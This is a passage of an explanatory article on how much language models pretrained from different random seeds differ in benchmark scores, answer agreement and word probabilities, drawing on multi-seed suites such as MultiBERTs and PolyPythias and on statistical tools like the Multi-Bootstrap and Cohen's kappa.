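# How similar are language models pretrained from different random seeds?

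## What does it mean to pretrain the same language model more than once?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers choose its training data, network design and settings, but the training process also depends on chance. The network's weights, the numbers inside it, start at random values, and it receives the training text in a random order. A computer derives these random choices from a number called the random seed. If developers repeat the training and change only the seed, they get a second model of the same size, trained on the same text, but with different weights. Since 2021, several research groups have done this and published the models to see how much of a model's behavior follows from its data and design and how much depends on chance.

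Chance differences between training runs matter because research on language models mostly studies a single copy of each model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that most published results come from a small number of released models, and that a finding about one may not hold for another built the same way. These differences also matter to anyone who hopes to use one model to check another, since the check fails wherever both make the same mistake.

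### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability $q$ for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really comes next, averaged over the $T$ positions in the text:

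$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, an optimizer shifts the model's weights (or parameters) slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, for 143,000 such steps each. Each batch had about 2 million tokens, so each model trained on roughly 300 billion tokens in all.

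BERT, an older kind of model that appears often in this research, learns instead by predicting masked (hidden) tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. Sellam and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens and masked up to 80 in each.

Pretraining produces a base model. Researchers may then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a narrower task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Fine-tuning also involves randomness, and its seed is separate from the pretraining seed. Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models that researchers have released for comparing pretraining seeds are base models, so they provide only indirect evidence about how two assistants would differ.

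### Recipe, run and seed

The recipe is everything developers fix before training starts (data, architecture, objective and settings), except the seed. A run is one complete execution of the recipe, and it yields one model. Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the recipe the "procedure" and the model the "artifact". They criticize researchers for testing the artifact and then drawing conclusions about the procedure.

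Some retrainings change the recipe. Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia family twice, and the second time they halved the batch size for three of the models and changed how far the learning rate falls by the end of training for the two largest. Some of the difference between an old and a new Pythia of the same size could therefore come from those changes, even though the two may look like runs of one recipe.

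The pretraining seed governs chance within a run. A random-number generator expands the seed into a long series of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same series. The training program draws on that series for several purposes:

- The initial weights. In the MultiBERTs runs these came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the extreme values cut off.
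- The order of the data, which settles what text shares a batch and when in training each batch comes up.
- Dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step so that the model does not lean too heavily on any of them. Some recipes leave it out; Pythia sets it to zero.

Changing the data order can change the training sequences themselves, as well as the order in which the model sees them. The Pythia software shuffles whole documents, then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore puts different documents next to each other and moves the cuts between sequences. For this reason, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "batch composition" in *PolyPythias*.

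A single seed can control all of these choices, or each can have its own. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, changed only the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. The PolyPythias release includes extra models with 160 million parameters, meant to vary either the initial weights or the data order but not both. The labels on such models need checking, because the original "weight-seed" models turned out to share both their initial weights and their data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found this by comparing the earliest saved weights, since two independent random starts are almost at right angles to each other. It also used the rare tokens that training had not yet touched to identify the data order.

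Two runs with the same seed can still diverge, because the seed does not control all the randomness in training. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines the partial results may vary between runs. According to the documentation of Determined AI, a platform for training models, its seed controls initial weights, data shuffling and dropout, among other things, but not floating-point rounding, particularly on GPUs.

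### The multi-seed suites

A multi-seed suite is a set of models trained with the same recipe but different pretraining seeds. Many suites also include copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers see when two runs diverge.

The early suites used BERT and GPT-2. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT at five sizes with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times per task. Stanford's Mistral project, which is unrelated to the French company, trained two sizes of GPT-2. Later suites used newer designs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained the Parc models, which use the standard transformer architecture and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All three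 received the same sequences at the same steps, so researchers can compare the effect of changing the seed with the effect of changing the architecture. DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for comparing training data. It covers 25 data recipes, with three runs of each at 1 billion parameters.

The newest suite is Delphi, which the open-source Marin community released in 2026. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses three Delphi runs at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters.

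| Suite | Model type | Sizes (parameters) | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues | BERT, masked-word | one (BERT-Base, 12 layers) | 25 | initial weights, data order | final; 28 more for each of five runs | yes |
| BERT models of Zhong and colleagues | BERT, masked-word | five, from 4 to 24 layers | 10 per size | initial weights, data order | final | yes |
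| Mistral project | GPT-2, next-word | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | overall seed | about 600 per run | yes |
| 7B models of Madaan and colleagues | Llama-2 architecture, next-word | 7B | 10 | initial weights only | 21 per run | no |
| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia, next-word | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | initial weights, batch composition | 154 per run | yes |
| Parc, Michaelov and colleagues | Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, next-word | 160M, 130M, 169M | 6 per architecture | initial weights, data order | 73 per run | yes |
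| DataDecide | OLMo, next-word | 1B, plus smaller sizes | 3 per data recipe | overall seed | several per run | yes |
| Delphi | Qwen 3 architecture, next-word | eleven, 447M to 9.7B | 3 per size | overall seed | several per run | yes |

The ten 7B models are the largest models pretrained with as many as ten seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues reported that they had not been released, so other groups cannot run new tests on them.

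Delphi may include larger runs than the table shows. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a largest run of 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and mentions multiple seeds at the suite's three highest compute budgets. The training budgets of the Delphi models in the table grow with model size, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens, so comparing small models with large ones also means comparing short training with long. PolyPythias models of every size were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

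Some pairs of models outside these suites are less clear examples of repeated pretraining. Two public Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters are labeled by seed, but one has no model card, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the pair out of their main fits. The largest pair they compare is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters each. Those two models share their early training and differ in more than a seed, so their similarity is little evidence of what a fresh run of the same recipe would produce.

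### Why the suites are small

Cost is the obstacle to pretraining the same language model more than once. Biderman and colleagues considered training Pythia with several seeds but decided against it because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Training all eight Pythia sizes once takes about 136,000 hours on A100 GPUs, including 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model. A 410M model takes 2,540 GPU-hours. At those rates, nine extra runs at each of 70M, 160M and 410M take about 36,700 GPU-hours, roughly half of a single 12B run. This helps explain why PolyPythias stops at 410M. The paper describes the decision as a choice of more seeds and more checkpoints over larger models.

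Repeating pretraining took a lot of compute even for BERT-Base, a small model by current standards. Each MultiBERTs run used 16 of Google's TPU chips for four and a half days, or about 1,728 TPU-hours, so the 25 runs took about 43,000 TPU-hours.

Researchers look for ways to save compute when they repeat pretraining. Zhong and colleagues shortened BERT's training passages from 512 tokens to 128, trained for more steps to compensate, and checked that accuracy did not change much. The Parc runs stop after 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what a Pythia model receives. Researchers can also repeat only part of a study. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens in its ordinary pretraining experiments at 3 billion parameters. It reports single runs for its main results and uses three seeds per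 method only as a check.

Three runs can show that seeds matter, but they can't measure the effect precisely. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from half the value observed in three runs to six times it. With ten runs the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the observed value, and with 25 to between 0.8 and 1.4. Most of the larger models have three runs, so for them a comparison of averages over many test items is more reliable than an estimate of spread from three total scores.

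### Five ways in which two runs can be alike

Whether two runs are alike depends on what one compares. The coarsest comparison is between benchmark scores, such as the percentage of science questions that each model gets right. The standard deviation of a score across runs that differ only in seed is the seed variance. (The name is loose, since a statistician's variance is the square of that number, but Madaan and colleagues use it in this sense.)

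Equal scores can hide different answers. Two models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right may fail on the same 20, or on two separate sets of 20, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. Comparing the models question by question reveals this, but some agreement arises by accident, especially in multiple-choice tests. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

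Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. With four equally common options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so models that agree on 70% of questions have a kappa of 0.6. van der Wal and colleagues compute kappa between each PolyPythias run and the original run, and call it inter-seed agreement.

An answer is only the top of a list of probabilities. Suppose that two runs both continue a sentence with "Paris", one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5. They give the same answer, but they would behave differently if a program sampled from their probabilities, as chat systems commonly do. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

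$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ are identical. If "Paris" has a single rival that takes the remaining probability, the divergence of the second run from the first is 0.37. For predicted probabilities, convergence between runs means that this number, averaged over many contexts, falls.

Models can also be similar or different internally. Comparing their weights directly is a poor way to measure this, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Researchers instead compare what the models' internal signals encode, or which components carry out a given step. Two runs might produce models that give nearly the same probabilities but compute them differently. If so, a method for inspecting or editing one model may not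 work on the other.

All these comparisons depend on the inputs. For a model trained on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, a web page that the developers held back is in-distribution because it is new text of the kind the model trained on. A chess game written as a list of moves is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it differs systematically from web prose. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this contrast, and their OOD texts include chess games from 2013, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics, each in its own notation. They allow that pretraining may have included some text of these kinds, and with web-scale data the line between in-distribution and OOD is seldom clear.

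Two runs can perform equally well on held-out web pages but differently on chess games. Training lowers the loss on the training text and constrains behavior elsewhere only indirectly, so the same recipe may produce many models that do equally well on familiar text but differ on unfamiliar text. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. An ordinary held-out test cannot detect it, however large the test is, because it uses the same kind of text as training.

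## Do separate runs reach the same benchmark scores?

On large tests, runs that differ only in seed usually score within a point or two of each other. The gaps are wider on small tests, and occasionally a run goes wrong during training and scores well below the others.

### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues report the most detailed figures, from ten 7B models. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens and tested it on 13 benchmarks at 21 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they took the standard deviation of the ten scores, then averaged the 21 results to get the seed variance. For comparison, they computed the usual 95% interval for a single model's score, which estimates how far the score might move if the model answered an equally large set of new questions of the same kind.

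| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Chance score | Mean score | Seed standard deviation | 95% test-sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | pick the likeliest continuation | 10,042 | 25 | 70.08 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 11,313 | 0 | 42.69 | 0.45 | ±0.83 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 0 | 29.10 | 0.87 | ±1.07 |
| MMLU, letter format | exam questions | 14,042 | 25 | 25.86 | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
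| MMLU, answer-text format | exam questions | 14,042 | 25 | 37.47 | 0.22 | ±0.79 |
| HumanEval | write short programs | 164 | 0 | 11.89 | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| COPA | pick a cause or effect | 100 | 50 | 78.80 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |

All scores are percentages. The means are for the finished models, while the last two columns are averages over the course of training.

A seed standard deviation of 0.21 on HellaSwag means two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The test-sampling interval is much wider, but it reflects uncertainty from the choice of test questions, which largely cancels out when developers compare two data mixes on the same questions. If a new mix raised HellaSwag by 0.8 points, the gain would fall inside the sampling interval, yet two runs of the same recipe would rarely differ by so much. Madaan and colleagues therefore recommend using the seed variance for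 such comparisons, although measuring it takes several expensive runs. Their figures may understate the spread between fully independent runs, because all ten models received the data in the same order.

The spread in scores between runs also changes during training. Early on, the models solve almost no programming problems, so their scores on those problems probably can't differ much. For the finished models, the spread was 0.12 points on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

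### Small tests and tests at chance level

COPA has 100 questions, so each is worth one point, and the standard deviation across seeds is about two questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, of which the average finished run solved 19 or 20. Its final standard deviation of 1.75 points is about three problems, so two runs that differ only in seed could easily score 10% and 13%. Someone who saw those scores might wrongly conclude that the second model's recipe was better for programming.

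Tests on which models score near chance have the opposite effect, making runs look more alike than they are. On the standard form of MMLU, where the model picks one of four lettered options, the ten runs averaged 25.86%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Models that guess will all score near 25%, whatever else they have learned. Madaan and colleagues also scored the same questions by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts. The average rose to 37.47%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell by more than half. The models had learned something about the material that did not show up in the letter format.

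In a longer run of a 13B model, the letter-format score stayed near chance until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. If the seed shifts the timing of such a jump, the scores of two runs could differ greatly for a while and then agree again. The experiment included only one model of that size, so it could not test this.

Another way to reduce noise is to score the probability a model gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers. Madaan and colleagues found that this raised the ratio of the mean score to the standard deviation across seeds on every benchmark they compared. On COPA, the ratio rose from 39 to 662. Part of that gain is an artifact, because the mean includes the score expected from guessing. After subtracting that score, the ratio on COPA rises only from 14 to 46, and on HellaSwag counting right answers gives the better ratio.

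### Scores in the other suites

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their 25 BERT models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark and on two versions of SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. On GLUE they fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the scores, which removes much of the randomness of fine-tuning. On most tasks, the BERT that Google originally released scored between the lowest and the highest of the 25. It scored higher than all of them on QQP, in which a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and lower than all of them on SQuAD.

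The QQP result alone means little, because with 26 models and ten tests, any given model would rank first or last by chance on an average of 0.8 tests. The SQuAD gap is more likely due to differences in the training recipe. The new models trained for two million steps instead of one million, used long passages throughout, and learned from a newer copy of the text because the original was unavailable. After one million steps, they matched the original model on SQuAD but lagged behind it on GLUE.

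Van der Wal and colleagues measured the accuracy of the PolyPythias models on eight tasks. On four of them, including the harder half of a set of school science questions called ARC, models of every size up to 410M scored no better than chance. On the other four, larger models consistently beat smaller ones, and runs of the same size scored similarly, with two exceptions at 410M. Accuracy also changed in similar ways across runs during training. It improved most after step 1,000, then dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Other researchers had already seen this late decline in small models and attributed it to the models' limited internal dimensions, so it seems to come from the recipe rather than an unlucky seed.

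*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differ in both initial weights and data order. Their averages over ten benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Averaging hides some of the variation between runs, because gains on one benchmark offset losses on another. Scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 48.1 to 49.4 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

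The runs differed more on BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The three runs scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3, a spread of 1.6 points. A few kinds of sentence account for most of the difference. On words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question around them, the scores were 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. On agreement between nouns and words such as "this" and "these", the scores were all between 95.3 and 96.2.

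BLiMP scores also swing between checkpoints of a single run. The researchers measured how a short warm-up on artificial data affects later training, using 12 combinations of model size and data. In half of the combinations, the effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the effect averaged over six checkpoints, while the effect on the ten-benchmark average kept the same sign in all 12. The three BLiMP scores above are already averages over six checkpoints, so a comparison of single checkpoints could easily show a larger gap.

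### Two runs that failed

The two exceptions in PolyPythias are the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracies of the ten runs at each model size on each of the four tasks where models beat chance. Only these two runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size and task.

The rule for outliers is rough. Fifty runs and four tasks give 200 scores, and if the scores followed a bell curve, around five would cross the threshold by chance. A very bad run also inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, so with ten runs no score can lie more than about three standard deviations from the mean. A second bad run can then look almost normal. Seeds 3 and 4 are convincing outliers mainly because both runs also had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and none of the other 48 runs did.

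The researchers also looked for signs of instability in the weights. For every checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they vary. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that a process moves through a few hidden stages and infers the current stage from measurements. Stable 410M runs passed through five stages in order. The two failed runs entered the third stage early, jumped from there to the fifth, and later fell back to the first. They began to diverge from the stable runs long before their accuracy dropped.

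The method cannot yet catch a failing run early enough to save much compute, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. It also explains little of the ordinary variation between healthy runs. The stage sequences explained 99% of the variation in accuracy at 410M, where some runs failed, but only 3% at 160M.

Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often this recipe fails at 410M parameters (the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%). They also don't prove that larger models fail more often. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models with a different recipe, and the final HellaSwag scores were so close that very likely none of those models failed this way.

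### Testing a difference with the Multi-Bootstrap

Researchers usually measure seed variance because they want to know whether a change to the recipe helped. The choice of seeds and the choice of test questions both add noise to the answer. Sellam and colleagues devised a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for the two together. It starts from a grid with one row for each test item and one column for each run, holding a 1 where the run got the item right and a 0 where it did not. The steps are:

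1. Draw as many runs as there are columns, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others drop out.
2. Separately, draw as many test items as there are rows, also with replacement.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn runs on the drawn items.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. The paper uses 1,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the resulting averages and read off the range that holds the middle 95% of them.

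With $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ items, the average in step 3 is

$$\hat{\theta}^{*} = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \ell(x_i^{*}, s_j^{*}),$$

where $\ell(x_i^{*}, s_j^{*})$ is the grid entry for the $i$-th drawn item and the $j$-th drawn run. If researchers have fine-tuned each pretrained model several times, they average over those fine-tuning runs first.

The procedure has two forms for comparing two recipes. The paired form applies when each model in one group shares a pretraining run with a model in the other, for example the same model before and after extra training. Each repetition draws one set of runs and one set of items, uses them for both groups, and records the difference between the two averages. The unpaired form applies when the groups have no such link, for example when their models have different architectures. It still uses the same items for both groups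 but draws the runs for each group independently. In either form, the share of repetitions in which the supposed improvement is negative serves as a p-value.

Pairing runs by seed helps because a seed that scores well in one group tends to score well in the other. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compared 3B models this way for three seeds, though without the Multi-Bootstrap. On the ten-benchmark average, the ordinary runs differed by up to 0.5 points, while the artificial-data warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over the ordinary run with the same seed. On BLiMP, the effect was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so an experiment with one seed could have found either a loss or a gain.

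Sellam and colleagues used the paired form to test whether two million training steps are better than one million, comparing both versions of five runs. Accuracy on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. Accuracy on RTE, a much smaller test of the same skill, rose from 64.4% to 65.5%. The RTE gain is larger, but its p-value was 0.14, so it could easily be noise.

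Ignoring the variation between runs or between test items can make a result look more certain than it is. When the same researchers compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both runs and test items, 0.053 when they resampled only the items, and 0.005 when they resampled only the runs.

When there is only one model to compare against, as with the original BERT, the procedure treats that model's score as fixed and doesn't account for how much other runs of its recipe would vary. On the newer version of SQuAD, the 25 models beat the original BERT by 1.9 to 2.9 points with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the new recipe beats this particular model, but weaker evidence that it beats the old recipe.

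The Multi-Bootstrap's mathematical guarantee assumes many runs and many test items. With three runs, one resample in nine picks the same run three times, and the spread of the resampled averages across seeds is about 18% too small. Most suites of larger models have only three runs per recipe, so the method would give them confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### How much of the spread is luck with the questions?

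A run that scores half a point higher than other runs may be a slightly better model, or it may have been lucky on that particular test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) argues that for well-trained image classifiers, such differences are nearly all luck. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories, 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. At the longest length, 64 passes through the training pictures, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

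Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so choosing the seed with the highest test score would gain almost nothing on new images.

The reason is that a score on a finite test depends on both the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items, and its luck on the items in the test. Jordan proves that, averaged over possible test sets, the variance of test scores is at least as large as the variance of true accuracy. For the longest training, the variance of test scores was about 20 times as large, which puts the standard deviation of true accuracy near 0.03 points.

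A simple formula describes the luck. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run of the recipe gets item $i$ right, so that $p_i$ captures how hard the item is. Suppose also that errors are independent given each item's difficulty: whether a run gets one item right has no bearing on whether it gets another right. The variance of the score over $n$ items is then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i).$$

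Items that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the sum, and items that half the runs get right add the most. For the longest training runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

The formula fails in some cases. After only four passes through the data, it predicts 0.22 points, but the measured figure was 0.56, and runs that did well on one half of the test also did well on the other. Jordan also found real differences between runs when training was unstable and when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. It is unclear which case language models resemble. Pretraining usually passes over most of its text only once, so it may be closer to the short training than the long.

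The 7B results suggest that the answer depends on the benchmark. For a given average score, the formula gives its largest value when all items are equally hard, and that value equals the test's ordinary sampling error. Independent errors therefore cannot produce a seed standard deviation much above the 95% interval divided by 1.96. This limit is 0.47 points for HellaSwag, and the measured 0.21 is well below it. The measured values exceed the limit on BIG-Bench Hard (0.87 against 0.55) and letter-format MMLU (0.57 against 0.37), so many items on those tests must have changed together between runs. A likely cause on MMLU is that some runs favor a particular letter, which changes their answers to many questions at once. The excess on BIG-Bench Hard implies that the runs' true accuracies differ with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

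Even where the formula holds, a narrow spread of scores is compatible with a lot of disagreement. Take an invented test with 10,042 items, the size of HellaSwag. Suppose that 15% of the items are coin flips, which each run gets right with probability 0.5, and that the outcome on every other item is the same in all runs. The coin flips number about 1,506, and each adds 0.25 to the sum, so the standard deviation of the score is

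$$\frac{\sqrt{1506 \times 0.25}}{10042} \approx 0.0019,$$

or 0.19 points, close to the 0.21 that Madaan and colleagues measured on the real HellaSwag. Two such runs would typically score within 0.3 points of each other. On each coin-flip item, however, there is an even chance that one run is right and the other wrong, so the runs disagree on 7.5% of the test, or about 750 items. A longer test would hide the disagreement even better. With four times as many items of the same kind, the standard deviation would halve to about 0.1 points, and the two runs would still disagree on 7.5% of them.

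## Do separate runs give the same answers and word predictions?

Two finished runs of the same training recipe give different answers to many questions, even when their overall scores are nearly equal. Their word predictions are strongly correlated, but the probabilities can differ considerably, especially for rare words and nouns.

### Agreement on multiple-choice questions

Two runs can get nearly equal scores and still disagree on hundreds of answers, as in the coin-flip test above. A high rate of agreement can also mislead, because much of it may be due to chance. Suppose that two runs answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each answers "yes" 90 times. Both answer "yes" on 83 questions, both answer "no" on 3, and they differ on 14, so they agree on 86% of the questions. But two models that each said "yes" to a random 90% of the questions would agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 +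 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

Van der Wal and colleagues tracked inter-seed agreement, the kappa between each PolyPythias run and the original, throughout training. On the easier half of ARC and on SciQ, another set of science questions, agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally common options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer on about 62% of the questions.

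The researchers suggest that the early peak occurs because all the models start out choosing the same wrong answer by default, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. The models could share this default because ARC scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer texts, and a model that has learned little beyond word frequencies will tend to favor answers made of common words. Kappa corrects for a shared preference for one letter, but not for a shared preference for common words, because the answer made of common words may be A on one question and C on the next.

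The same researchers also compared each run's answers during training with its final answers. This kappa was also about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then rose until the end of training. So two finished runs agree with each other about as much as a finished run agrees with its own checkpoint from 7% of the way through training.

Kappa is a flawed measure of shared errors because its chance level ignores the content of the questions, so two runs can have a high kappa simply because both are often right. Suppose two runs take a four-option test and make unrelated errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If each run scores 50%, they agree on a third of the questions and kappa is 0.11. If each scores 80%, they agree on 65% and kappa is 0.54. A kappa of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of shared strengths and weaknesses when runs get half the questions right, but no evidence of them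 when runs get 80% right.

### How often BERT runs disagree

Zhong and colleagues' BERT models let us compare the errors of separate runs with independent errors on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. If two runs each have accuracy $a$ and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on a fraction $2a(1-a)$ of the items.

| BERT size | Accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Disagreement if errors were independent | Pretraining share of variance |
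|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 74.3% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 38% | 32% |
| Small | 76.7% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 36% | 32% |
| Medium | 78.9% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 33% | 26% |
| Base | 81.2% | 0.2 | 8.5% | 10.6% | 31% | 19% |
| Large | 83.8% | 0.2 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 27% | 14% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published figures. In both columns of measured disagreement, the fine-tuning seeds differ.

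Runs from different pretraining seeds disagree on about one item in ten, but their overall accuracy varies by only 0.2 or 0.3 points because the disagreements nearly cancel. With two Large runs, only the first is right on about 5% of the items, and only the second is right on about another 5%.

Two Large runs disagree on 10% of the items, far below the 27% expected if their errors were independent. Both are wrong on about 11%, compared with fewer than 3% under independence. When one run gets an item wrong, the other usually does too.

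Fine-tuning causes most of the disagreement. Two copies of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned with different seeds, already disagree on 7.2% to 8.6% of the items, and using a different pretraining seed as well adds only 1.5 to 3.5 points. To separate the two sources, Zhong and colleagues split the variance of each item's result. Let $c$ be 1 if a model gets the item right and 0 if it does not, and let $P$ and $F$ be the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Then

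$$\mathrm{Var}(c)=\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}_F[c]\big)+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}_F(c)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the pretraining variance, which measures how much the success rate on the item, averaged over fine-tuning runs, varies across pretrained models. The second term is the fine-tuning variance, the average spread among fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model. With only five fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, the estimated success rates are noisy. This noise would inflate the first term, so the researchers estimate it and subtract it.

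Averaged over all items, the pretraining variance was 0.017 for Mini and 0.007 for Large, while the fine-tuning variance was 0.036 for Mini and 0.043 for Large. Pretraining accounted for about a third of the total in the two smallest models and a seventh in the largest. Across the three tasks and two scoring methods, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times as large as pretraining variance. These shares apply only to models that need fine-tuning before they can do the tasks. The PolyPythias models were tested without fine-tuning, so their disagreements come entirely from pretraining.

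### Errors that come from the recipe

Because runs disagree this much, comparing one model from each of two recipes is a poor way to find which items one recipe handles better. In one comparison, BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of the MNLI items and better on 7%. But two Base models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on about 8% of the items, so chance could explain many of the items on which BERT-Large looked worse.

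Zhong and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of the runs of each size get each item right. On most items, runs of the same size are either all right or all wrong, but on a sizable minority some are right and others are wrong. They then checked whether Large models do worse than Mini models on any items. To measure how many apparent declines would arise by chance, they sorted the runs into two mixed groups, each containing half of the Mini runs and half of the Large runs, so that any difference between the groups must be due to chance. Subtracting the declines in the mixed groups from those in the comparison of Mini with Large gives a lower limit on the share of items where the larger model is truly worse.

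Mini did better than Large on about 4% of the MNLI items, even though Large is 9.5 points more accurate overall. On 0.9% of the items, Mini's success rate was at least 90 percentage points higher than Large's, and chance would produce almost no differences of that size. Errors in the answer key explain some of these cases. One of the researchers checked a sample of items without knowing which group they came from, and judged the official label correct for 66% of the items where Large did so much worse, compared with 86% of the others. But on many correctly labeled items, almost every Large run still makes the same mistake, whatever its seed.

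### Measuring the gap between probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the runs' probabilities instead of their answers. It is the average extra loss from predicting with one set of probabilities when the words follow another.

Suppose that only "tea" and "coffee" can come next, and that the first run gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the second run gives 0.6 and 0.4, its divergence from the first is

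$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.09.$$

If the second run instead gives 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.43. The probability of "tea" moves by about 0.2 in both cases, but in this one the second run gives almost no probability to a word that has a real chance in the first run, which greatly increases the KL divergence.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the KL divergence to track how alike the PolyPythias runs are at different points in training. They define convergence in a context $x$ (the tokens so far) as

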